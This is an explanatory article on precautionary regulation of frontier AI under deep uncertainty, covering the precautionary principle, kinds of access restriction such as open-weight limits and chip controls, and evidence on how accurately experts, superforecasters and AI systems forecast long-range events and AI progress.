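# Precautionary regulation of AI under deep uncertainty and the limits of long-range forecasting

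## What are precaution, deep uncertainty and restricted access?

Precautionary regulation means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established that it will occur. In AI policy, it mostly takes the form of access restrictions, which limit who may use, download, train or sell a powerful AI model. Governments impose some restrictions, and AI companies adopt others voluntarily. They apply mainly to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. People fear that such models could cause harms ranging from large cyberattacks to a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The worst of these harms have never happened, so the case for restricting access relies on forecasts, and critics doubt that anyone can forecast them well enough to justify the restrictions.

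Four premises lie behind most of the dispute:

1. Some harms from AI could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. Their probability rests on long-range judgment, often about events ten or more years ahead, because no record of past cases exists.
3. People are bad at that kind of judgment.
4. Restrictions have certain costs now, since researchers, firms and ordinary users go without a tool they could have had.

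People who accept all four still reach opposite conclusions. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argued that rules cannot prevent harms nobody could have identified beforehand. In this view, some harm is inevitable while society learns how the new systems behave, and governments do better to arrange redress and insurance than to try to prevent it. The argument is stronger against rules based on a list of dangers than against a delay or a limited release, which holds back a model whatever the danger turns out to be. Insurance is also little help if the loss is too large for anyone to pay.

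The philosopher Read argued in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that if climate models are unreliable, the reason to act is stronger, because the worst case may be worse than the models suggest. Read applied this argument only to activities with a relatively small upside and an open-ended downside. Whether frontier AI's upside is relatively small is disputed, because its benefits may be very large.

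A third answer relies less on forecasting. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) recommends that governments build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital can keep offline backups without knowing the odds of an AI-assisted attack. Resilience helps less against the irreversible harms in the first premise, because society may not recover from them.

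So the premises alone do not determine a conclusion. Each camp adds a view about how to act when probabilities are unavailable, and usually an unstated assumption about which restriction is being considered.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) limited the word "risk" to uncertainty that people can measure because they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. They may know this by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer with ten thousand policies cannot tell which houses will burn but can tell roughly how many. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can assemble such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

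Knight admitted that the line between risk and uncertainty is blurry. Even real uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them by almost any shared feature, so it is not absurd for a forecaster to group AI with earlier technologies. Knight also observed that a person facing a single decision will express an opinion as a fraction of successes in a number of trials, then treat it like any other probability. A stated "5% chance of an AI catastrophe" could be a fraction of this kind, and readers can't tell from the number alone whether it came from actuarial data or a hunch.

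Knight also argued that a sensible person rarely treats a decision as wholly isolated, because errors partly cancel over a lifetime of similar decisions. He made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake. A disaster that ended or crippled a society would be a similar exception, because there would be no later decisions to offset the mistake.

People can sometimes judge that one policy is riskier than another without knowing the probabilities. Someone may be confident that publishing a model with strong hacking skills makes a major attack more likely than keeping it on a company's servers, but not know whether it makes one 10% more likely or ten times as likely. That may be enough to rank the two policies by safety, but it doesn't show whether the safer one's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

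Deep uncertainty is the condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of events, or the full list of outcomes. The core of this definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), a study of how to plan decades ahead, written at the American research institute RAND. Their third item was disagreement about how to value the outcomes, not an incomplete list of them. They treated surprise, meaning events that are hard to imagine from today's experience, as a separate feature of the long term. In decision theory, an incomplete list of outcomes is called "ignorance", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

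AI supplies an example of each form:

- *Unknown probabilities.* Advanced models can help with certain hacking tasks. Régis and colleagues point out that nobody can yet estimate how much this will raise the frequency or severity of attacks across an economy. The outcome is familiar and only the number is missing.
- *Disputed models.* A model's behaviour in a controlled test does not always predict its behaviour in use. Two analysts can accept the same test results and still expect different things after release, because they disagree about how the one relates to the other. More results of the same kind will not bring them together.
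- *Unlisted outcomes.* Nobody can name one of these in advance, but Howell describes where they might come from. Developers release systems whose outputs have no fixed range into human institutions that nobody fully understands either, and the combination may produce harms that appear on no one's list.

The AI dispute also involves the kind of disagreement about values that Lempert and colleagues had in mind. Two people might agree on every probability and still disagree about how many medical discoveries it is worth delaying to slightly reduce the chance of disaster.

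Much existing law is nonetheless written in terms of risk. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into tiers, from minimal to "unacceptable" risk, and requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate how likely harms to health, safety or fundamental rights are. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objected that nobody can calculate the probability or the impact for some AI technologies, so the tiers make their risks look more precisely known than they are. The objection seems fair for the rarest and largest harms, but it is weaker for a tool that screens job applicants, because an auditor can count its errors across thousands of cases.

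### The precautionary principle in three strengths

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before science has established it. The rules were written partly in response to cases like asbestos, where regulators disregarded early signs of lung damage because no one had proved the causal link. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, cite a catalogue of 19 interpretations of the principle, which they reduce to three of increasing strength.

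The mildest version holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments agreed at a United Nations conference. If serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps against it. A nearly identical declaration that European ministers made at Bergen two years earlier did not require the steps to be cost-effective. Wiener and Rogers's main complaint is that Principle 15 rules out one argument for waiting but leaves open what to do instead. They note that certainty is never full, so every regulator already acts without it.

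A stronger version holds that uncertainty justifies action, so a regulator may step in against a credible threat even if cause and effect remain unproven. Wiener and Rogers illustrate this version with the first half of the *Wingspread Statement* (1998), which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at a meeting in the United States. The example fits imperfectly because this version only permits a regulator to act, whereas the Wingspread participants wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken", which is closer to a duty.

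The strongest version shifts the burden of proof, which the *Wingspread Statement* places on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". Applied to AI, this would require a developer to show that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it, whereas milder versions require the government to justify stepping in. The Cato Institute's *paralyzing principle* points out that some strong formulations also drop the requirement that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel reports that critics consider the principle empty when read weakly and irrational when read strongly.

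Whichever version a government picks, it still has to decide how grave the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and how strong a remedy follows. Principle 15 requires fairly grave harm, sets no minimum standard of evidence, and limits remedies to cost-effective ones. A law that merely permits the government to act could cover only mass-casualty harms, require a failed safety test as evidence, and allow nothing harsher than a delay. The same choices arise if the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The developer might have to prove that no harm will occur, or only that the harm is tolerable, and might meanwhile face a complete ban or only have to keep the model in a closed trial.

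How strongly a government words the precautionary principle therefore doesn't determine how strict its rules are. A government could put the burden of proof on developers and then accept a two-week test as sufficient. Another could start from the modest wording of Principle 15 and ban a technology for years if it judged the ban cost-effective. Wiener and Rogers offer a more useful criterion, that a measure is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of harm. They add that every level of precaution trades false negatives against false positives. In AI regulation, a false negative lets through a model that turns out to be dangerous, and a false positive holds back a harmless one. Some philosophers try to settle this trade-off with a formal decision rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and courts have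 their own tests for how much evidence is enough.

### What an access restriction can look like

"Restricting access" can mean anything from a month's delay to a ban on building the technology. The table lists the measures roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | Who is restricted | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, which waits for the results | Yes; it ends with the test, and only the delay is lost |
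| Staged release | Users in the later groups | Yes; the developer can speed up or stop at each stage |
| Selected users only | Everyone outside the chosen group | Yes; the developer can widen the group at any time, though outsiders do not get the lost months back |
| Licensing | Developers, sellers or users without a licence | Yes, but usually only through an agency or a new law |
| Limits on open weights | Developers who want to publish, and everyone who would have downloaded | The limit can be lifted; publication cannot be reversed |
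| Chip controls | Buyers, and sometimes renters, of advanced AI chips | On paper; by then buyers may have built up other suppliers |
| Development ban | Every developer the law can reach | By repeal, though lost years and scattered research teams are hard to recover |

Testing an AI system does not by itself restrict access to it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a 30-day window in which US national security agencies could examine the AI systems most capable of cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and the agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework for the tests by early August. Such tests produce information,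 but they restrict access only if a bad result can delay the release, either by law or because the company has bound itself to wait.

A licence to sell a model resembles ordinary product regulation, but a licence to publish a model's parameters may raise a constitutional question in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) notes that it is unclear whether those parameters count as speech, and advises building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

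Open-weight models change what every other measure can achieve. The weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reported that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. It also cited a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that gap holds, restricting only closed American models keeps a given level of hacking skill out of general circulation for around half a year. That may be long enough to repair the most exposed software,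 but it is short compared with the decades over which some of the feared harms might unfold.

Extending the limits to open weights is difficult. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) considers, among other questions, whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, and the chipmaker Nvidia both opposed blanket bans in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

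The table also shows that strictness and permanence are separate. A limit on open weights is fairly strict, but a government can lift it next year, whereas a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Defenders of restrictions can therefore argue for them without a precise forecast. This argument is weaker for a long ban, whose losses accumulate and may never be recovered, and it needs evidence about what happened when companies withheld models.

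### Probability forecasts, calibration and the Brier score

Researchers can test the third premise, that people judge distant events badly. They ask people for forecasts as probabilities ("a 70% chance that this happens by December") and later compare the forecasts with what happened.

Among other things, they check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them occur. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

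The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ the stated probability and $o_i$ the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose Ana forecasts whether four AI models will pass a certain exam this year and gives them 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%. The first two pass and the others fail. Her squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0375. Ben answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated here, since half the models passed, but Ana has the better Brier score because she gave higher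 probabilities to the models that passed than to those that failed.

Scoring forecasts works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 1% and Ben puts it at 10%, a disagreement large enough to change policy. If no catastrophe occurs, Ana scores 0.0001 on the question and Ben scores 0.01. Ana's lower score is better, but she gave this outcome a 99% chance and Ben gave it 90%, so it favours her estimate by a factor of only 1.1. A hundred comparable questions would show more clearly whose estimates were better, because about one event would occur if Ana were right and about ten if Ben were. Nobody has a hundred comparable cases for AI catastrophes, and this same lack of comparable cases led Knight to separate uncertainty from risk. Researchers can score forecasters on other questions, mostly ones that resolve within a year or so, but must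 then decide how far that record applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

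## How accurate are forecasts, and how fast does accuracy fall with time?

Much of what researchers know about experts' forecasts of world events comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Harford writes that Tetlock began this work because highly respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Tetlock asked such people for probabilities and then waited to see what happened.

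### Expert Political Judgment

The project, Expert Political Judgment, covered about 60 countries, and Tetlock published the main results as a book in 2005. Each expert judged four countries, two inside their own field and two outside it, on about seventeen questions, including whether the governing party would keep its majority, whether economic growth would speed up, and whether defence would take a larger share of public spending. For most questions, Tetlock offered three possible outcomes, such as "rise", "fall" and "stay about the same", and the expert gave each one a probability. A person who picks one of three outcomes at random will be right a third of the time, which provides a crude benchmark.

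The short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and the long-term ones were mostly for three to five. Tetlock also asked about events 10 and 25 years away, but hardly any of those dates had arrived by 2005.

Muehlhauser (2019) revisited these results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average in the short term and 16 in the long term. Tetlock also measured discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Experts' forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13% in the long term. For people forecasting outside their field, the figures were 14% and 13%. Forecasts were therefore weak at both ranges, but only slightly weaker in the long term.

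The project has a harsher reputation than that. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and Muehlhauser had assumed from this claim that the decline was larger. Some reviewers exaggerated further, claiming that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that the project never showed this. Experts did struggle to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies on questions about changes of leader, policy or economic indicators. But the project had no data on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond about five years. A critic of AI restrictions can cite it to show that elections and growth rates are hard to predict a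 few years out, but not that longer-range forecasting is impossible.

### The 25-year study

Tetlock and colleagues scored two groups of forecasting questions, the longest of which came due in 2022. For the first group, Tetlock asked in 1988 and again in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion backed it. For the second group, Tetlock added 40 questions in 1997 on whether a region would secede or a border would move.

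Thirteen people answered in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Thirty-four answered in 1997, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession. On each topic, everyone else counts as a generalist, though all were highly educated.

The table compares their Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two mechanical forecasters. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country a probability of change equal to the true frequency for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

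| Topic | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Always "no change" | Always the true frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
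| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's error grew with time, about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones. Some of that growth occurred because the questions get harder over longer periods. Few countries change in five years, so "no change" is nearly always right, but it is wrong more often as more countries change. A fairer measure of skill is how much forecasters reduced the error of a mechanical forecast based on the true frequency of change. Nuclear specialists reduced it by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. On borders, forecasters reduced it by over a third at ten years but only by about an eighth at 25. These fractions are rough because the published scores are rounded, but the difference between the two subjects is large.

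Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to the cases where a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the cases where it did not. Generalists gave 52% and 13%.

Specialists could also have achieved their successes by warning indiscriminately, since a nuclear expert has some professional interest in nuclear danger. Tetlock and colleagues checked this by counting every forecast above 50% as a warning. Of the nuclear specialists' 66 warnings, 15 were false (23%), compared with 37 of the generalists' 83 (45%). When forecasts were below 50%, the event still happened in 2% of the specialists' cases and 4% of the generalists'. On borders, about a quarter of both groups' warnings were false, and about a tenth of their forecasts below 50% were wrong.

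Tetlock and colleagues find it most plausible that the spread of nuclear weapons is easier to forecast than border changes because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that moves a border. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The forecaster worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea, and put North Korea five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

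The study acknowledges several weaknesses. The samples were small, the measures of expertise were crude, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round it to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The study also used slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and it concedes that history was fairly calm in those years.

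An even bigger limitation may be that only three countries changed nuclear status during the period. Dozens of forecasts about Pakistan are still about only one country, and the scores would look different if North Korea's programme had collapsed. But when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also obtained the bomb, the specialists kept their lead. The study provides one good counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless, but it can't establish how often such forecasting works.

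### How small annual risks add up

A long-range forecast often starts from a risk per year, which the forecaster then has to stretch over decades. If the chance of an event is $f$ in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

The term $(1-f)^T$ is the chance of getting through all $T$ years without the event. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war for a century is then $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is 63.4%.

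When people convert a 1% annual risk into a risk for the century, they tend to make one of two mistakes. Some add up the years and get 100%. Others in effect average them and get about 1%. The forecasters in the 25-year study did better than either group, but most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their figure too little for longer periods. With a constant risk, 10% over five years becomes 41% over 25. A possible explanation in the study is that people stay too close to the first number they wrote down.

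The formula is also very sensitive to its starting figure. An annual risk of 0.1% gives a 9.5% chance of at least one event in a century, while an annual risk of 1% gives 63%, so two people who almost agree about next year can disagree widely about the next hundred years. The formula also requires a known, constant annual risk, which people lack under deep uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the chance of at least one event in a century is 43% instead of 63%, because in half the cases nothing ever happens. Plugging a best guess into the formula therefore overstates the long-run danger when the guess is uncertain.

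Tetlock also asked about nuclear war in 1997. On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred, or about 0.5% a year in both cases. The generalists said 13% and 42%, which corresponds to 1.4% a year for the first decade and 0.5% a year for the century. The generalists may have expected the danger to fade, or they may not have raised their ten-year estimate enough to cover a century.

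The specialists scored better than the generalists because no nuclear war happened. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the generalists would have scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the true annual risk in those years was 5%, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

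A researcher could check forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s instead of waiting decades for new studies. Muehlhauser tried this and learned little, because he could not find a large, varied collection of forecasts that had been properly scored. People usually defend or dismiss long-range forecasting by citing a few old predictions that came true or failed.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One prediction from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the relevant sources only had figures for other years. Hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can assess their calibration. We can also rarely tell whether a correct forecast was difficult, because no one asked ordinary educated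 people the same question at the time.

To get better data, Muehlhauser commissioned a study by Mullins (2018), who set out to score at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some strange results. One forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was fairly close, but Mullins marked it wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Mullins also scored predictions that don't concern the timing of any event, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and gave many of them a timing error of zero.

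The sample was also unrepresentative by design. Muehlhauser had picked source documents whose authors seemed careful, understood their subject and wrote for a serious audience, so even an unambiguous score would have reflected better-than-usual forecasting. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the results, including pessimistic ones. The exercise does support being specific in AI policy, because a warning like "AI will become dangerous within decades" will be as impossible to score in 2050 as the 1964 weather forecast is now, unless its author says what would count as danger and by when.

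### AI systems as forecasters

Short-range forecasting has become much better. After Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock ran tournaments in which some people, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently accurate over many questions. They earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. According to figures that Open Philanthropy published, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at saying which outcome was more likely about a year before a question closed, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were also about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy could still decline slowly over longer periods, and one-year results are not enough to determine how accurate a 20-year forecast would be.

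By late 2026 the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. One of the main tests, ForecastBench, asks for probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out. The questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and conflicts, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. On the market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median.

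*Not So Fast* is a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. Its main objection is that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally do better in teams. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable as those scores age. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems partly copy the market prices they receive with the questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten those prices. The superforecasters had not beaten them either, so this result casts more doubt on the test than on the case that AI systems match superforecasters.

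The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by regularly setting a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they lost the summer round by 0.26, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, an AI system came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, cautions in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that these placings are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

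### Questions that nobody has tested

All of these contests cover short periods. The 297 questions scored in Metaculus's spring round all resolved between January and May 2026. A government considering a restriction on AI models usually needs answers to other kinds of questions.

A regulator would want to know, for instance, how the chance of a major cyberattack changes if a company publishes a model's weights. That is a conditional forecast, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but the Institute is still preparing a proper measurement. Even a good conditional forecast may mislead. If companies publish weights mainly in years when defences are strong, attacks would be rarer after publication even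 if publication made no one safer.

AI systems also answer long-range questions. In July, Alexander asked two of them how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because three forecasters who rely on similar evidence can all be wrong together, and nobody can check the forecasts before 2040. Asking a model to forecast past events as if it did not know the outcomes would be faster, but it works badly because models struggle to ignore what they have learned. The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on such tests.

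Very small probabilities are harder still to forecast. The same review found that 38% of the winning bots in a 2025 tournament had a floor and a ceiling on their forecasts. These limits are sensible in a tournament because they keep one confident mistake from ruining a bot's score for the season. But a bot with a floor of 1%, for example, gives the same forecast for a one-in-a-hundred disaster and a one-in-a-million one, which may call for very different policies. The 25-year study had a cruder version of this problem, with no probabilities between zero and 10%.

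How far ahead anyone can forecast therefore depends on the subject. Some questions about AI resemble the nuclear ones. Specialists might usefully forecast how many companies will be able to train a frontier model fifteen years from now, because that depends partly on chips, electricity and large buildings, which take time to produce and are difficult to hide. Forecasters have no past frequency and no settled engineering to help them predict whether people will lose control of one of those models. A forecaster's good record on this year's elections and interest rates is a reason to listen to them about loss of control, but no study has shown that skill at forecasting months ahead extends to decades.

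## How well have people forecast AI progress?

Forecasts about AI have a shorter record, but researchers have now scored several sets of them. Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores (models' results on standard tests), and their record on economic effects is mixed. Hardly anyone has scored forecasts of harms, though harms matter most to a government considering an access restriction.

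### Benchmark scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

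| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

It is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors on the four questions as one large mistake than as four, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all of them. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities together gives this combination of results a chance of roughly one in 30,000, but that calculation assumes the questions are unrelated.

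The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much progress on green technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their better AI forecasts are therefore only weak evidence that they understood AI better.

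Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a field to its top sixth, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

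Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks before. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Participants guessed too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and the number of new research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. The forecasts were only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, and those made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

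Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results that AI models would achieve by the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
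| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of the starting scores were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%, so people who took o3 into account had a smaller remaining gain to predict. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but a later correction to the result widened the gap between the two to nearly 13 points. The largest miss was on Cybench, probably because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and many expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

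Most respondents had heard of the survey through X or an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to surpass unaided human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Only one of their five median forecasts was too high, although such a group might be expected to exaggerate progress.

People who expected slower progress made larger errors. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, which it describes in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future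 of AI Research* notes that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, another member of the panel, later compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. The comparison is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but some of the misses are too large for that to explain. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI system's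 solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low guesses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated small percentage gains as little progress. If progress on a benchmark is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and a benchmark with a very low score may be only a few doublings from being solved.

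### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. It describes in detail how AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it would probably happen later than in the scenario.

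In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, estimated how fast each measurable quantity was moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

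The overall figure depends on the averaging method. In February, grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while counting the same predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the range at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They are grading their own predictions, though they publish each prediction and its result.

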